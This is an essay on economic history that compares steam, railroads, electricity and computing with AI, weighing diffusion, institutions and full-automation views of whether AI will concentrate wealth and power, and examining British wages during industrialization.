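# What past general-purpose technologies tell us about AI-driven concentration of power

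## General-purpose technologies and the kinds of power they can concentrate

A general-purpose technology is one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and makes other inventions possible. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the standard examples, and many economists now include artificial intelligence (AI). The earlier technologies changed who held the great fortunes, which firms led the economy, who could sway a government and which countries could dominate others, sometimes concentrating power and sometimes spreading it. People who expect AI to concentrate wealth and power cite this history, as do people who expect the opposite. Comparing the cases requires some agreement on which technologies count and what "concentration" means.

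### Three tests

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the usual definition of a general-purpose technology in a 1995 paper. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) restates their three criteria. The technology should spread to most sectors (pervasiveness), get better over time and so keep lowering its users' costs (improvement), and make it easier to invent and produce new products or processes (innovation spawning).

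The light bulb shows that wide use alone does not make a technology general-purpose. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* that cheap bulbs reached almost every workplace and raised output per hour, but the direct gain stopped growing once everybody had them. Electric power kept producing gains because engineers kept improving it and other people kept inventing things that used it. Jovanovic and Rousseau concede that the tests for a general-purpose technology are a matter of degree, since most technologies meet each of them to some extent.

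The dates below are approximate. The steam and railroad dates come mostly from Crafts's *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003). The electricity and computing dates come mostly from Jovanovic and Rousseau, who start an era when the technology reaches one percent of the power or capital in the median industry.

| Technology | Invention and first commercial use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Steam | Newcomen's pumping engine, 1712; Watt's patent, 1769 | Level with water power in Britain about 1830; ahead of it in the United States in the 1860s |
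| Railroads | Stephenson's first locomotive, 1814; Liverpool and Manchester line, 1830 | British trunk routes in place by the early 1850s |
| Electricity | Practical dynamo, 1867; New York's first central station, 1882 | One percent of power in the median US manufacturing industry in 1894; plateau about 1929 |
| Computing | Electronic computers, 1940s; microprocessor, 1971 | 1980s and 1990s |
| Generative AI | Transformer design, 2017; ChatGPT, 2022 | About a fifth of US firms in early 2026, and rising |

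Steam easily meets the test of improvement. On Crafts's figures, the coal needed for a given amount of work fell from about 30 pounds in Newcomen's engines to 12.5 in Watt's, 5 in the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century and 2 by the early twentieth. Steam was less pervasive than its reputation suggests. In 1870, a century after Watt's patent, mining and cotton textiles still used almost half of Britain's steam power, while farming and most services outside transport hardly used any. The inventions that steam made possible also came late. Inventors first developed the major advances in textile machinery for other power sources, and Crafts thinks the wider benefits of steam mattered much more after 1850 than before.

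Scholars disagree about whether railroads count as a general-purpose technology, because they do only one thing, moving goods and people, while electricity lights rooms, drives machines and runs computers. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey offer two definitions in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. The narrower one requires many uses, which excludes railroads. The wider one, which they prefer, requires only that a technology be widely used, which includes railroads, the printing press and the three-masted sailing ship. Crafts avoids the choice by treating railroads as an outgrowth of steam, since trains at first depended wholly on steam engines. The wider definition seems better for questions about power, because a railroad's power over a town that has no other way to ship its grain does not depend on how many different things a train can do.

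Electricity and computing both meet all three tests, but to different degrees. American manufacturers in nearly every industry adopted electric power at about the same time, most rapidly between 1899 and 1919. Computers spread less evenly. By 1975 computer equipment and software made up more than 5 percent of the capital stock in a few sectors, while other sectors did not adopt them on a large scale until after 1985. Jovanovic and Rousseau find that computing did much better than electricity on the other two tests. Its price fell at least 100 times faster than the price of electricity had, and patents and trademarks rose more sharply.

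AI has clearly improved. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024, and that the price of a unit of computing on graphics chips fell by about 24 percent a year from 2007 to 2024. AI has also led to other inventions, including coding assistants, software agents that carry out long tasks, and new ways of controlling robots.

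Estimates of AI adoption vary with the businesses sampled. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 percent of American businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, based on a nationally representative survey. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports more than half by September 2026, apparently based on payment records from the company Ramp, whose customers are not representative of American businesses. A McKinsey survey skewed toward large corporations found 88 percent in late 2025.

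Much of the gap comes from firm size, which is itself relevant to the concentration of power. Software developer Simon Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) charts Census figures published in October 2026, which show that 40.7 percent of firms with 250 or more employees use AI, against 23.8 percent of those with 20 to 49. Use can also be infrequent. Half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13 percent used it daily, according to a Gallup poll that Baily and colleagues cite.

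Baily and colleagues call the evidence that generative AI is a general-purpose technology "suggestive", and the OECD working paper *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* reaches a similar view. Both assessments now look cautious, because adoption has kept rising. The open question is how deeply firms will reorganize around AI.

### Four meanings of concentration

Arguments that AI will "concentrate power" may be about people, firms, governments or countries, and evidence about one of these is often weak evidence about the others.

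Among people, concentration means concentration of wealth and income. The top wealth share is the fraction of all household wealth held by the richest group, often the richest one percent. The Gini coefficient covers everyone. It is the average gap in income (or wealth) between every pair of people, divided by twice the average income (or wealth). It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything.

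People easily mistake the labor share, the part of national income paid for work, for a measure of inequality. It classifies income by source, regardless of who receives it. A chief executive's salary counts as labor income, and the dividends behind a retired nurse's pension count as capital income. A fall in the labor share therefore widens the gaps between people only if ownership of capital is more unequal than pay. It usually is, but laws and savings habits can change that.

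Concentration of production is measured by the largest firms' share of all business assets or sales, for example the share held by the top one percent. Political power is the ability to decide or block what the state does. The easiest measure of it is the share of adults who have the right to vote, but this is crude because it doesn't capture, for example, a company's influence over elected legislators.

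Power between states is even harder to measure. Historians often use a country's share of world manufacturing output, reasoning that factories supply both export earnings and weapons. For AI, a country's share of the world's compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models) might be a better measure.

These measures can move in opposite directions. In the United States between the 1930s and the 1970s, the largest firms' share of business assets rose while the richest households' share of wealth fell. Suppose one town has a hundred bakery companies that all belong to a single family, and another has one giant bakery owned by the pension funds of ten thousand workers. Production is more concentrated in the second town, but wealth is more concentrated in the first. So the size of the leading AI companies does not settle what will happen to household wealth, let alone who will control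 the state, and a claim about either needs its own argument.

### Natural monopoly, and why size is not market power

The costs of some technologies favor a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more firms could.

Suppose a rail line between two towns costs $1,000,000 a year to finance and maintain, however much it carries, and each ton of freight adds $1. The towns ship 100,000 tons a year. One company can carry everything for $1,100,000, or $11 a ton. If a second company builds a parallel line and each takes half the freight, the total cost is $2,100,000, or $21 a ton.

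Competition between the two companies is also unlikely to last. Once both lines exist, each company gains from any customer who pays more than $1 a ton, so a price war can push the price far below what would cover the cost of the track, until one company fails or the two merge. The survivor might then charge $15 a ton and, if the towns still ship the same amount, earn $400,000 a year above its costs. A newcomer will hesitate to build, since the survivor can cut its price nearly to $1 as soon as the new line opens.

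Whether one company can serve a market more cheaply than several depends as much on the size of the market as on the structure of its costs. If each line can carry at most 100,000 tons and the towns ship a million, they need ten lines, and ten companies can run them about as cheaply as one.

Railroads and electricity grids closely fit the model of a natural monopoly because their owners had to sink large sums before the network could earn anything. *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure* (Cave, Waterson and Battisti, 2023) contrasts this with computers, which users could buy bit by bit. AI's costs somewhat resemble a railroad's, since a model costs a great deal to develop and little to provide to one more user (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026, *AI and the Economy*). This is a reason to look for natural monopoly in AI, but it doesn't establish one, because several companies have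 already paid to develop leading models and answering each request still takes chips and electricity.

Market power is a firm's ability to hold prices above the competitive level, and large firms don't always have it. A supermarket chain may own thousands of stores and a sizable share of the industry's assets, but if each store has a rival across the road, a 5 percent price rise will mostly send shoppers to the rivals. The chain may even have grown large by charging less. A tiny business can have a great deal of market power over nearby farmers if it runs the only grain elevator at a remote rail stop. A firm's share of industry assets is therefore not enough to tell whether its customers are paying too much.

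An owner with market power does not necessarily keep most of the value its network creates. Economists have estimated how much American railroads were worth to the whole economy in 1890, including gains to people who never owned railroad shares. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of one such project, the railroads captured only 8 percent of the social return on their capital. Some railroads could still have badly overcharged some customers, but the profits of a network's owners can be a poor guide to its total effect.

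### What a handful of cases can show

Four earlier technologies are a small sample, and they are not independent, since railroads began as an application of steam and computers run on electricity. Bekar and colleagues add that a general-purpose technology rarely arrives or disappears on a definite date, so anyone comparing eras has to choose somewhat arbitrary endpoints. Electricity's era ended around 1929 if one looks at when adoption leveled off, but it continues today if one looks at the inventions that still depend on it.

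The economic historian Alexander Field has asked whether steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to belong in one category. Bekar and colleagues reply that the three share the defining technical traits, and that the category is useful in models of growth. That is a fair defense for growth theory, but it is weaker for a study of power, because none of those traits concerns ownership. A mill owner could buy a steam engine outright, but a shipper could not buy a private rail network, and that difference may matter more for power than anything the two technologies share.

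If economists count only technologies that transformed the economy as general-purpose, they will find that general-purpose technologies transform economies. To avoid this circularity, Bekar and colleagues define the class by technical traits. Their definition includes lasers, which spread everywhere but caused little disruption because they fitted the existing economy.

Other events also make it hard to isolate a technology's effects. The American electrification era of 1894 to 1929 included the First World War, the federal income tax of 1913 and the extension of the vote to women in 1920. We cannot rerun those decades without electric motors or without the war to compare the outcomes. Cave and colleagues warn that historical sequence does not establish cause and that a suitable base case is often missing.

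Even for output, which is much easier to measure than political influence, an estimate of a technology's effect can depend mostly on the imagined alternative. Earlier estimates suggested that without railroads, American GDP in 1890 would have been around 3 percent lower. *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) also counts the gains from expanding production in places where businesses had been using too little labor, capital and materials. Including those gains raises the estimated loss to about 25 percent, according to the Becker Friedman Institute. Estimates of how railroads affected legislatures should be treated as at least as uncertain.

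Comparing countries helps because the technology stays roughly the same while other things vary. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* compares electric power in American, British, French, German and Japanese manufacturing in the early twentieth century. It reports no general boost to productivity, and gains that varied widely. This counts against any simple rule that a given technology produces a given result, but it does not identify what caused the variation.

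The effects of a technology can also reverse over time. Jovanovic and Rousseau find that in both the electricity and the computing eras, productivity at first grew more slowly than in the decades just before, then sped up. Wages may follow a similar course. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, recounts the view that real wages stagnated in early industrial Britain while output per worker rose, and that pay kept pace with productivity only after the middle of the nineteenth century. On that account, observers in 1830 and 1900 would have drawn opposite conclusions about how steam affected workers, both from sound evidence. The present is about as far from ChatGPT's release in 2022 as 1773 was from Watt's patent. AI is spreading much faster than steam did, so the comparison exaggerates how early it is, but the wage data still cover only the first few years.

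## Three readings of the historical record

Nearly everyone who cites the history of general-purpose technologies accepts that people in industrial countries live far better now than people did before steam power, and that some workers suffered badly along the way. They disagree about why the gains eventually spread. In the diffusion view, owners could not keep the gains to themselves. In the institutions view, owners shared only where law and organized groups forced them to. In the break view, owners shared because they needed people's labor, and with AI they may stop needing it.

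### The diffusion view

The popular form of this view is that technology has made lives better before and will do so again, which is roughly how Schlott (2026) puts it in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a column for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The fuller argument includes a mechanism:

1. Competition drives the price of a new technology down toward the cost of providing it, so customers receive most of its value.
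2. Customers go on to invent new uses for the technology, and its owners have no claim on most of what they invent.
3. Firms and governments need decades to reorganize around a general-purpose technology, however quickly the technology itself improves, so people have time to correct the harms.
4. AI resembles the earlier technologies in all these respects.

Conclusion: AI's gains will spread well beyond the companies that develop it, and slowly enough for societies to adjust.

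The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reject this conclusion, but their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) illustrates well how competition spreads gains. Suppose a few families own all the oases in a desert and earn a lot by selling water while it is scarce. Any one family can earn more by digging another well, but if they all keep digging, the price falls faster than sales grow. If they end up selling ten times as much water at a twentieth of the old price, their combined income halves, and everyone else has plenty of cheap water.

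The story depends on the families competing, since a single owner would stop digging. It also depends on people having less and less use for extra water, and Trammell and Patel doubt that the same will hold for AI. For railroads, at least, the companies' small share of the social return fits the diffusion view well, but it does not show which customers and workers received the rest.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known defenders of the claim that reorganization takes decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning those methods into products, and adopting the products. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk trace one example through these stages. Large language models were the invention, the AI code editor was a product, and individuals then began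 to use such products to make simple apps. The last stage, adaptation, might bring software tailored to each person.

Each stage has its own speed limit, and the last is often the slowest because it can require many people to change their rules together. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years.

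Fast progress in AI does not refute this view, because its proponents expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and see people and organizations as the bottleneck. Only evidence about adoption and its effects can test it. So far that evidence is mixed. American firms have taken up AI far faster than British firms took up steam, but few workers were using AI daily at the end of 2025.

Slow change also does not guarantee shared gains. Narayanan and Kapoor name inequality as a likely downside of AI, because earlier technologies in capitalist societies produced it. Decades of gradual change help workers only if someone uses that time to help them. *AI as Normal Technology* supports the view that wealth will spread only when combined with the claims about competition and users' inventions, which need their own evidence.

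The diffusion view implies that most jobs will change and few will vanish. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI systems to become a growing part of people's work. *AI: A Normal Technology?*, an essay in the newsletter Arpitrage, adds that automation shifts talent toward newer problems. On this view, AI developers may become very large firms, but their customers should receive most of the value. Governments would stay in charge, and their main job would be to prepare for unpredictable shocks, which Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience. They also predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This matters for political power because the owner of a far more persuasive system could use it to manipulate voters.

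### The institutions view

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson have a name for the belief that rising productivity pulls everyone's wages up with it: the "productivity bandwagon". They think the history of industrial Britain refutes it as a general rule. Their book *Power and Progress* (2023) develops the case, and Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, restate it more briefly. With the step about politics spelled out, it runs:

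1. Demand for workers depends on what one more worker would add to output, which can differ greatly from average output per worker.
2. Automation can raise the average while lowering what one more worker adds. Wages then rise only if cheaper production leads to enough hiring elsewhere, or if people also invent new tasks for workers to do.
3. Even when demand for workers rises, they may gain little if they can neither bargain collectively nor vote.
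4. Laws, and the groups strong enough to change them, determine whether workers can bargain. They also influence whether firms build machines that replace people or machines that make people more useful.

Conclusion: whether AI's gains spread is a political choice, and they probably will not spread far where owners already dominate politics.

A simple example shows the difference between the average worker's output and what an additional worker would add. Suppose ten weavers with hand looms together make 100 yards of cloth a day, and an eleventh would add 10 more. The owner then installs machines that four people can run to make 200 yards a day. Output per worker rises from 10 yards to 50. But a fifth person would have no machine to run, and might add 2 yards a day by clearing jams. The owner has little reason to hire that person, or to pay the other four well if plenty of weavers are looking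 for work.

This can still turn out well for workers. Cheaper cloth may sell so well that the owner buys more machines and hires people to run them, or other industries may expand. In the British cotton industry, cheap machine-spun yarn created much more work for handloom weavers until power looms took over the weaving. Acemoglu and Johnson regard new tasks as the more powerful remedy, and find that these became widespread in Britain only after about 1850.

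Acemoglu and Johnson take the point about bargaining from the historian E. P. Thompson, who stressed that factories shifted power from workers to owners and that the government stopped workers from organizing. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832. On this account, machines had reduced the demand for British workers' labor by 1820, and the workers also had no means of claiming a share of what the machines produced.

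Two commentators have applied this kind of reasoning to the United States of 2026. In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* (2026), the economist Paul Krugman imagines AI arriving in the 1950s or 1960s, when taxes were steeply progressive and antitrust policy was strong. He thinks the country would very likely have contained the damage. AI has instead arrived when, by his account, wealth at the top is far more concentrated than in the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century. He expects this concentration to make AI's effects worse unless the damage itself provokes a political reaction.

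Ethan Zuckerman, in *AI's railroad to corruption* (2026), compares AI with the Gilded Age. He cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that American spending on data centers for AI will reach $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or 3.63 percent of GDP a year. Railroad construction took 2.24 percent of GDP a year from 1870 to 1890. Zuckerman says the wealthy of the railroad era bought politicians, and reforms such as the secret ballot came only decades later. He thinks AI invites the same outcome because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, whereas a student can start a website in a dormitory.

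Neither argument is conclusive. Krugman's thought experiment can't be tested, and the two periods it compares differed in much besides tax and antitrust law. The investment figures are partly a forecast. They show how much AI's owners have at stake, which is weak evidence about whether those owners will get their way in legislatures.

A more general problem is that someone who credits unions whenever wages rise, and blames weak unions whenever they don't, can explain any history. A fair test would compare countries that adopted the same machines under different laws, and check that the laws changed before the wages did.

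This view predicts that wages in jobs exposed to AI will stagnate or fall by default, but will keep up with productivity where workers have bargaining power and where firms use AI to create new tasks. Acemoglu and Johnson add that AI may worsen the jobs that remain, for example through closer monitoring. The view also predicts that the largest firms will turn their wealth into political influence unless competition law and limits on lobbying stop them. Government can either add to the concentration of power or limit it, and countries with similar AI should end up with quite different distributions of income.

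### The break view

David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. Within two years he had changed his mind. In a private letter of 1821, which Acemoglu and Johnson quote, he wrote that if machines could do all the work that labor then did, there would be no demand for labor. Nothing of the kind was possible in 1821. The break view starts from the possibility that AI will make Ricardo's hypothetical real:

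1. Every earlier general-purpose technology left human labor necessary for production.
2. Owners who accumulated more machines therefore had to compete for people to work with them, which pushed wages up. Workers could also win concessions by refusing to work or to fight.
3. AI and robots may eventually bring full automation, the condition in which machines can do all work as well as people and more cheaply.
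4. Owners would then no longer need workers, and rulers might no longer need their cooperation.

Conclusion: after full automation, income would go to whoever owned the capital, and the fact that earlier gains spread would be little comfort.

Trammell and Patel give the economic half of this argument. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In their view, he was mostly wrong about the past because capital needed workers to use it, so accumulating more capital lowered its returns and raised wages. They argue that full automation would make him right, because capital would no longer need workers. The highest Gini coefficient for income recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that inequality might settle at something like 0.95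 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, and could keep rising if they did not.

They do not say when any of this will happen, and they allow that the labor share could rise first. That could happen if AI makes most things cheap but some important goods still require people, because demand for those people would soar. Either rising or falling wages in the early 2030s would therefore be consistent with the break view. This is a problem for anyone who wants a warning sign, because the view makes its distinctive prediction only for the time when people are no longer a bottleneck.

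Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that such a time is in sight. They consider superintelligence, under most definitions, either incoherent or impossible, and they argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI. They have, however, started to look more closely at one route to full automation, recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. They gave it little space in 2025, but by November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues were founding a laboratory partly to measure progress toward it. In their first test, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents had produced. This result is decent evidence about the agents of mid-2026 but much weaker evidence about those of 2030, especially since the same researchers expect rapid improvement.

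The political half of the argument is less certain than the economic half. Citizens whose labor nobody needs would still have votes, at least at first, and they could elect a government that taxed the owners of the machines. But elites may have accepted mass voting partly because they depended on workers and soldiers, and if so, the vote may not survive for long without that dependence. Historians and political scientists disagree about why elites gave way, so we should have low confidence about whether losing that dependence would endanger the vote.

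If the break view is right, labor's share of income eventually falls toward zero. The important firms become the ones that own robots and computers, and many of them may stay privately held, so ordinary savers couldn't buy shares in them. Governments would get their revenue from capital and rely on machines for security, so they would have less reason to keep the public healthy, educated or content.

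### Where two readings can both be true

The diffusion view could be right about the past and the break view about the future. Trammell and Patel more or less say so, since their case that AI will be different depends on capital accumulation having helped workers until now. Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold the diffusion view, also leave room for this. They describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's but decline to predict what comes after it. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could sensibly plan for factories but could not have foreseen computers.

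Even a slow transition can end in a break with the past. An economy might take forty years to reorganize around AI and still reach a point where employers need almost no workers. That would be safer than getting there in five years, because people could pass laws while their labor still gave them leverage. But it might be harder to notice, because no single year's change would look alarming.

Gains can also spread among users while production becomes more concentrated. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, sees this pattern in personal computers, the internet and mobile phones, and expects it again with AI. A village shopkeeper and a multinational bank may both get cheap translation and bookkeeping from the same three suppliers. In that case, Zuckerman could still be right about the suppliers' influence over legislatures, even though the diffusion view would be right about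 what the shopkeeper can afford.

The diffusion and institutions views have moved closer together. Kapoor and colleagues now write that institutions need "serious reforms", which Acemoglu and Johnson would hardly dispute. But the two sides have different failures in mind. Most of Kapoor and colleagues' examples are rules that keep useful AI from reaching people, such as slow drug testing and bans on legal advice from AI. Krugman worries about rules too weak to make owners share the gains. A government could fix either problem without fixing the other, or could even make the other worse, for instance by abolishing professional licensing that had also protected workers' pay.

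The institutions and break views agree on much of the remedy. Trammell and Patel conclude that, assuming the rich do not become unusually generous, a global and steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from growing extreme. Such a tax is itself an institution. The two views disagree about who could still get it passed. Krugman hopes the harm from AI will provoke a pushback against the very rich. If past reforms succeeded because workers could halt production, a pushback after full automation may come too late, and countries would need the tax in place beforehand.

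### What evidence would separate them

Makrehchi proposes several tests of whether AI is continuing the old pattern. One is whether labor markets, schools and law adapt to it within years or are overwhelmed within months. This is a reasonable test of speed, but it cannot distinguish a slow transition that leaves people with useful work from one that does not. Another is whether AI systems materially improve their own training without human oversight. This test bears more directly on full automation but does not address who would own the result.

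The historical questions below are easier to investigate than the ones about AI, but we could answer them clearly and still not know whether full automation is coming.

| Question | Would favor the diffusion view | Would favor the institutions view | Would favor the break view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did wages eventually rise with productivity? | They rose at similar times under very different laws | They rose after workers gained unions, votes or new tasks | They rose where employers were short of labor, and lagged where machines replaced it |
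| Who kept the gains from networks such as railroads? | Customers, even without regulation | Owners, until laws restrained them | Either answer fits, since the owners still needed workers |
| Why did elites accept wider voting and higher taxes? | Growth made sharing cheap | Organized groups forced them to | They depended on workers, soldiers and taxpayers |
| What happens to pay as AI takes over more tasks? | People move to new tasks and pay recovers in most countries | Pay recovers mainly where workers can bargain | Pay eventually falls even where unions are strong |
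| Who keeps the income from AI? | Customers, as rivals catch up and prices fall | It varies with competition law and taxes | Owners, whose share keeps growing as AI becomes abundant |

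## Steam in Britain: did wages rise with productivity?

Britain was the first country to industrialize with steam, so it has the longest record of how pay responds to a general-purpose technology. Economic historians broadly agree that British real wages (wages adjusted for prices) grew steadily from the mid or late 1830s. They disagree about the previous half century, when factories were spreading. By several estimates, the average worker's standard of living hardly changed in that period. The institutions view depends heavily on evidence from those decades.

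### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels complained in 1845 that English industrialists were growing rich on their workers' misery. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named this period of slow wage growth after him. On Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, but real wages rose by only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. Labor's share of national income fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to about 50 percent in the middle of the nineteenth, and recovered by 1900. The annual rate of profit on capital rose from about 10 percent to more than 20 percent, then leveled off.

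Allen explains both phases by a shortage of capital. New machines made workers more productive only when there were also mills, canals and houses for the people who moved to the towns, and hiring more workers could not easily make up for a lack of these. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily producers can use capital in place of labor. If it is 1, a 10 percent fall in the price of capital relative to labor leads producers to use about 10 percent more capital per worker. Allen estimates it at roughly 0.2 for Britain in 1810, so the same fall would lead to only about 2 percent more. When capital is scarce and this hard to replace, its owners can charge much more for it, and profits take a larger share of income.

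The shortage eventually cured itself, because property owners saved part of their growing income (workers, on average, saved nothing). Allen estimates that

investment = (0.196 × profit share + 0.138 × rent share) × national income

Investment comes to about 7 percent of national income when profits and rents are each 22 percent, roughly their level in 1770, and to about 9 percent when profits are 38.5 percent and rents are 12.5 percent, as in 1840. In this explanation, which doesn't involve unions or votes, Britain had enough capital to match its technology by the middle of the nineteenth century, and from then on higher productivity raised wages.

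Allen fitted his model only to the division of income in 1770 and 1860, and it still produced the turning point in wages at the right date, which counts in its favor. But he reports that the model works almost as well when he refits it to the economist Gregory Clark's rival wage data, in which workers did considerably better. Because the model can fit both histories, it is not strong evidence for either.

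### What workers bought and what they made

There are two reasonable ways to turn a money wage into a real wage. Dividing it by the price of what workers buy gives the consumption wage, which measures their standard of living. Dividing it by the price of what they make gives the product wage, which is the one to compare with productivity when calculating the labor share.

Suppose a mill worker makes 100 yards of cloth, which sell for 12 pence a yard, and earns 720 of the 1,200 pence. The worker spends it all on bread at 9 pence a loaf, so the wage buys 80 loaves. Better machines then raise output to 150 yards, and competition cuts the price to 8 pence a yard. The cloth still sells for 1,200 pence in total, and the worker still earns 720 pence, enough for 80 loaves. The consumption wage, measured here in bread, has not changed. But 720 pence now buys 90 yards of cloth instead of 60, so the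 product wage has risen by half. Productivity has risen by the same proportion, so the labor share is still 60 percent. Someone who compared the unchanged number of loaves with the rise in output would wrongly conclude that the labor share had fallen to 40 percent.

Crafts argues in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020) that Allen's falling labor share is largely an error of this kind. Allen could hardly have avoided it, since nobody published a suitable index of British output prices until 2015. Crafts keeps Allen's consumption wages as the measure of living standards but uses the new index to calculate the labor share.

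| | 1770 | 1800 | 1830 | 1840 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker (1770 = 100) | 100 | 114 | 125 | 144 | 164 |
| Consumption wage (1770 = 100) | 100 | 109 | 114 | 127 | 155 |
| Product wage (1770 = 100) | 100 | 104 | 124 | 140 | 167 |
| Labor share, Crafts | 61% | 56% | 61% | 59% | 60% |
| Labor share, Allen's data as Crafts tabulates them | 57% | 56% | 50% | 49% | 44% |

Allen had anticipated the objection and also calculated the labor share from money values, which avoids the choice of index. He found that it fell from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841, but he relied on older estimates of national income. The evidence on the labor share now favors Crafts, because Allen's own later study of British social classes, which Crafts cites, puts it at 56.6 percent in both 1798 and 1846.

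Engels may still have been right about living standards. Even on Crafts's figures, the average worker could buy only 14 percent more in 1830 than in 1770. Some other estimates show larger gains. Between 1780 and 1840, Allen's consumption wage rises by about 18 percent and Clark's by 46.5 percent. *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2019), which argues that day wages understate what workers earned over a year in this period, finds a rise of 35 percent. *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, published by the pro-technology think tank ITIF, calls the story of stagnating wages "at best contested and, at worst, simply wrong". The story is contested, but calling it simply wrong goes too far.

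If product wages kept up with productivity but living standards did not, some of the gains must have gone to the people who bought British goods, many of whom were foreigners. By 1840 a given quantity of British exports bought 44 percent less from abroad than it had in 1801, mainly because cotton cloth had become much cheaper. This fits the diffusion view's claim that customers receive much of the value of a new technology, although the gains that went to customers abroad did little for British workers.

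Cheap cloth helped British workers too, but not much, because working families spent about 65 percent of their budgets on food around 1830. The Corn Laws, tariffs on imported grain that Parliament tightened in 1815 and repealed in 1846, made food more expensive. The economic historian Jeffrey Williamson estimated that repeal raised the real wages of unskilled workers by 12 percent. If so, the Corn Laws could account for the entire gap of about 9 percent between the consumption wage and the product wage in 1830.

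*The Economic Consequences of Sir Robert Peel* (Irwin and Chepeliev, 2020) estimates that removing a 28 percent tariff on grain would raise real wages by only about 1 percent. In the simulation, the average price of grain in Britain falls by only 4 percent, because foreign suppliers raise their prices as British demand grows and because imports supplied only 10 to 15 percent of the market. Williamson had assumed that foreign prices would stay the same and that farmers could not turn grain fields into pasture. Irwin and Chepeliev's assumptions are more realistic, and their model comes close to the actual fall in British wheat production. But it underestimates the growth of imports, so the true effect on wages may have been somewhat larger. Even if it was 3 percent, the Corn Laws would explain only about a third of the gap.

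### Population growth, and the small part played by steam

Population growth probably held wages down more than the Corn Laws did. It rose from about 0.36 percent a year between 1700 and 1770 to 1.13 percent a year over the next half century. When land is limited, each additional worker adds less to output. Crafts calculates that in earlier times such growth would have cut real wages by about 25 percent by 1820, but they rose by 12 percent. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) therefore attributes the pause to population growth rather than to capital owners taking the gains.

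Allen partly agrees, since the pause disappears from his model if he holds the population constant. But he points out that the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising quickly, so population growth cannot be the whole cause. Bouscasse and colleagues reasonably reply that land mattered much less to production by then. Either way, no rich country today has population growth like that of early industrial Britain, so an important cause of the pause may be absent in the age of AI. But AI systems themselves could act like a flood of new workers, as the break view expects.

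Steam cannot have caused much of the pause either. Crafts estimates that between 1800 and 1830 it added 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker, out of a total of 0.31. Its contribution rose to 0.20 points a year between 1830 and 1850 and 0.41 between 1850 and 1870. Living standards therefore improved only once steam was adding substantially to productivity growth. That doesn't prove that steam raised wages, but people who cite Engels' pause as a warning about general-purpose technologies are mostly citing the effects of textile machinery, expensive food and a growing population.

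### The handloom weavers and Ricardo's change of mind

Whatever happened to the average worker, machines ruined the handloom weavers, a large group whose history Acemoglu and Johnson describe in detail. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, machines had cut this to 300 hours. Many hand spinners lost their work, but weaving the cheap yarn was still a hand trade that people could learn quickly and do at home. Former spinners and many others took it up. In 1806 Britain had 184,000 handloom weavers, who earned about 240 pence (one pound) a week, twice as much as cotton factory workers.

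A weaver earned 99 pence a week by 1820 and only 75 by 1830. A parliamentary committee reported that a weaver's weekly income could buy an average of 281 pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat around 1800, but only 103 pounds by the early 1820s.

Acemoglu and Johnson blame the fall in handloom weavers' pay on the power loom, a weaving machine that factories adopted from the 1810s. Judging by their own figures, it was probably not the only cause, at least at first. In 1820 Britain had about 14,000 power looms and 240,000 handloom weavers. Even if each loom did the work of several people, the looms could have replaced only a minority of the weavers, yet pay had already fallen by more than half. The number of weavers had also grown by 56,000 since 1806, so overcrowding in a trade that almost anyone could enter was probably a large part of the problem. Power looms later replaced most handloom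 weavers. Britain had at least 100,000 of the machines by 1833, and only 43,000 handloom weavers remained by 1850.

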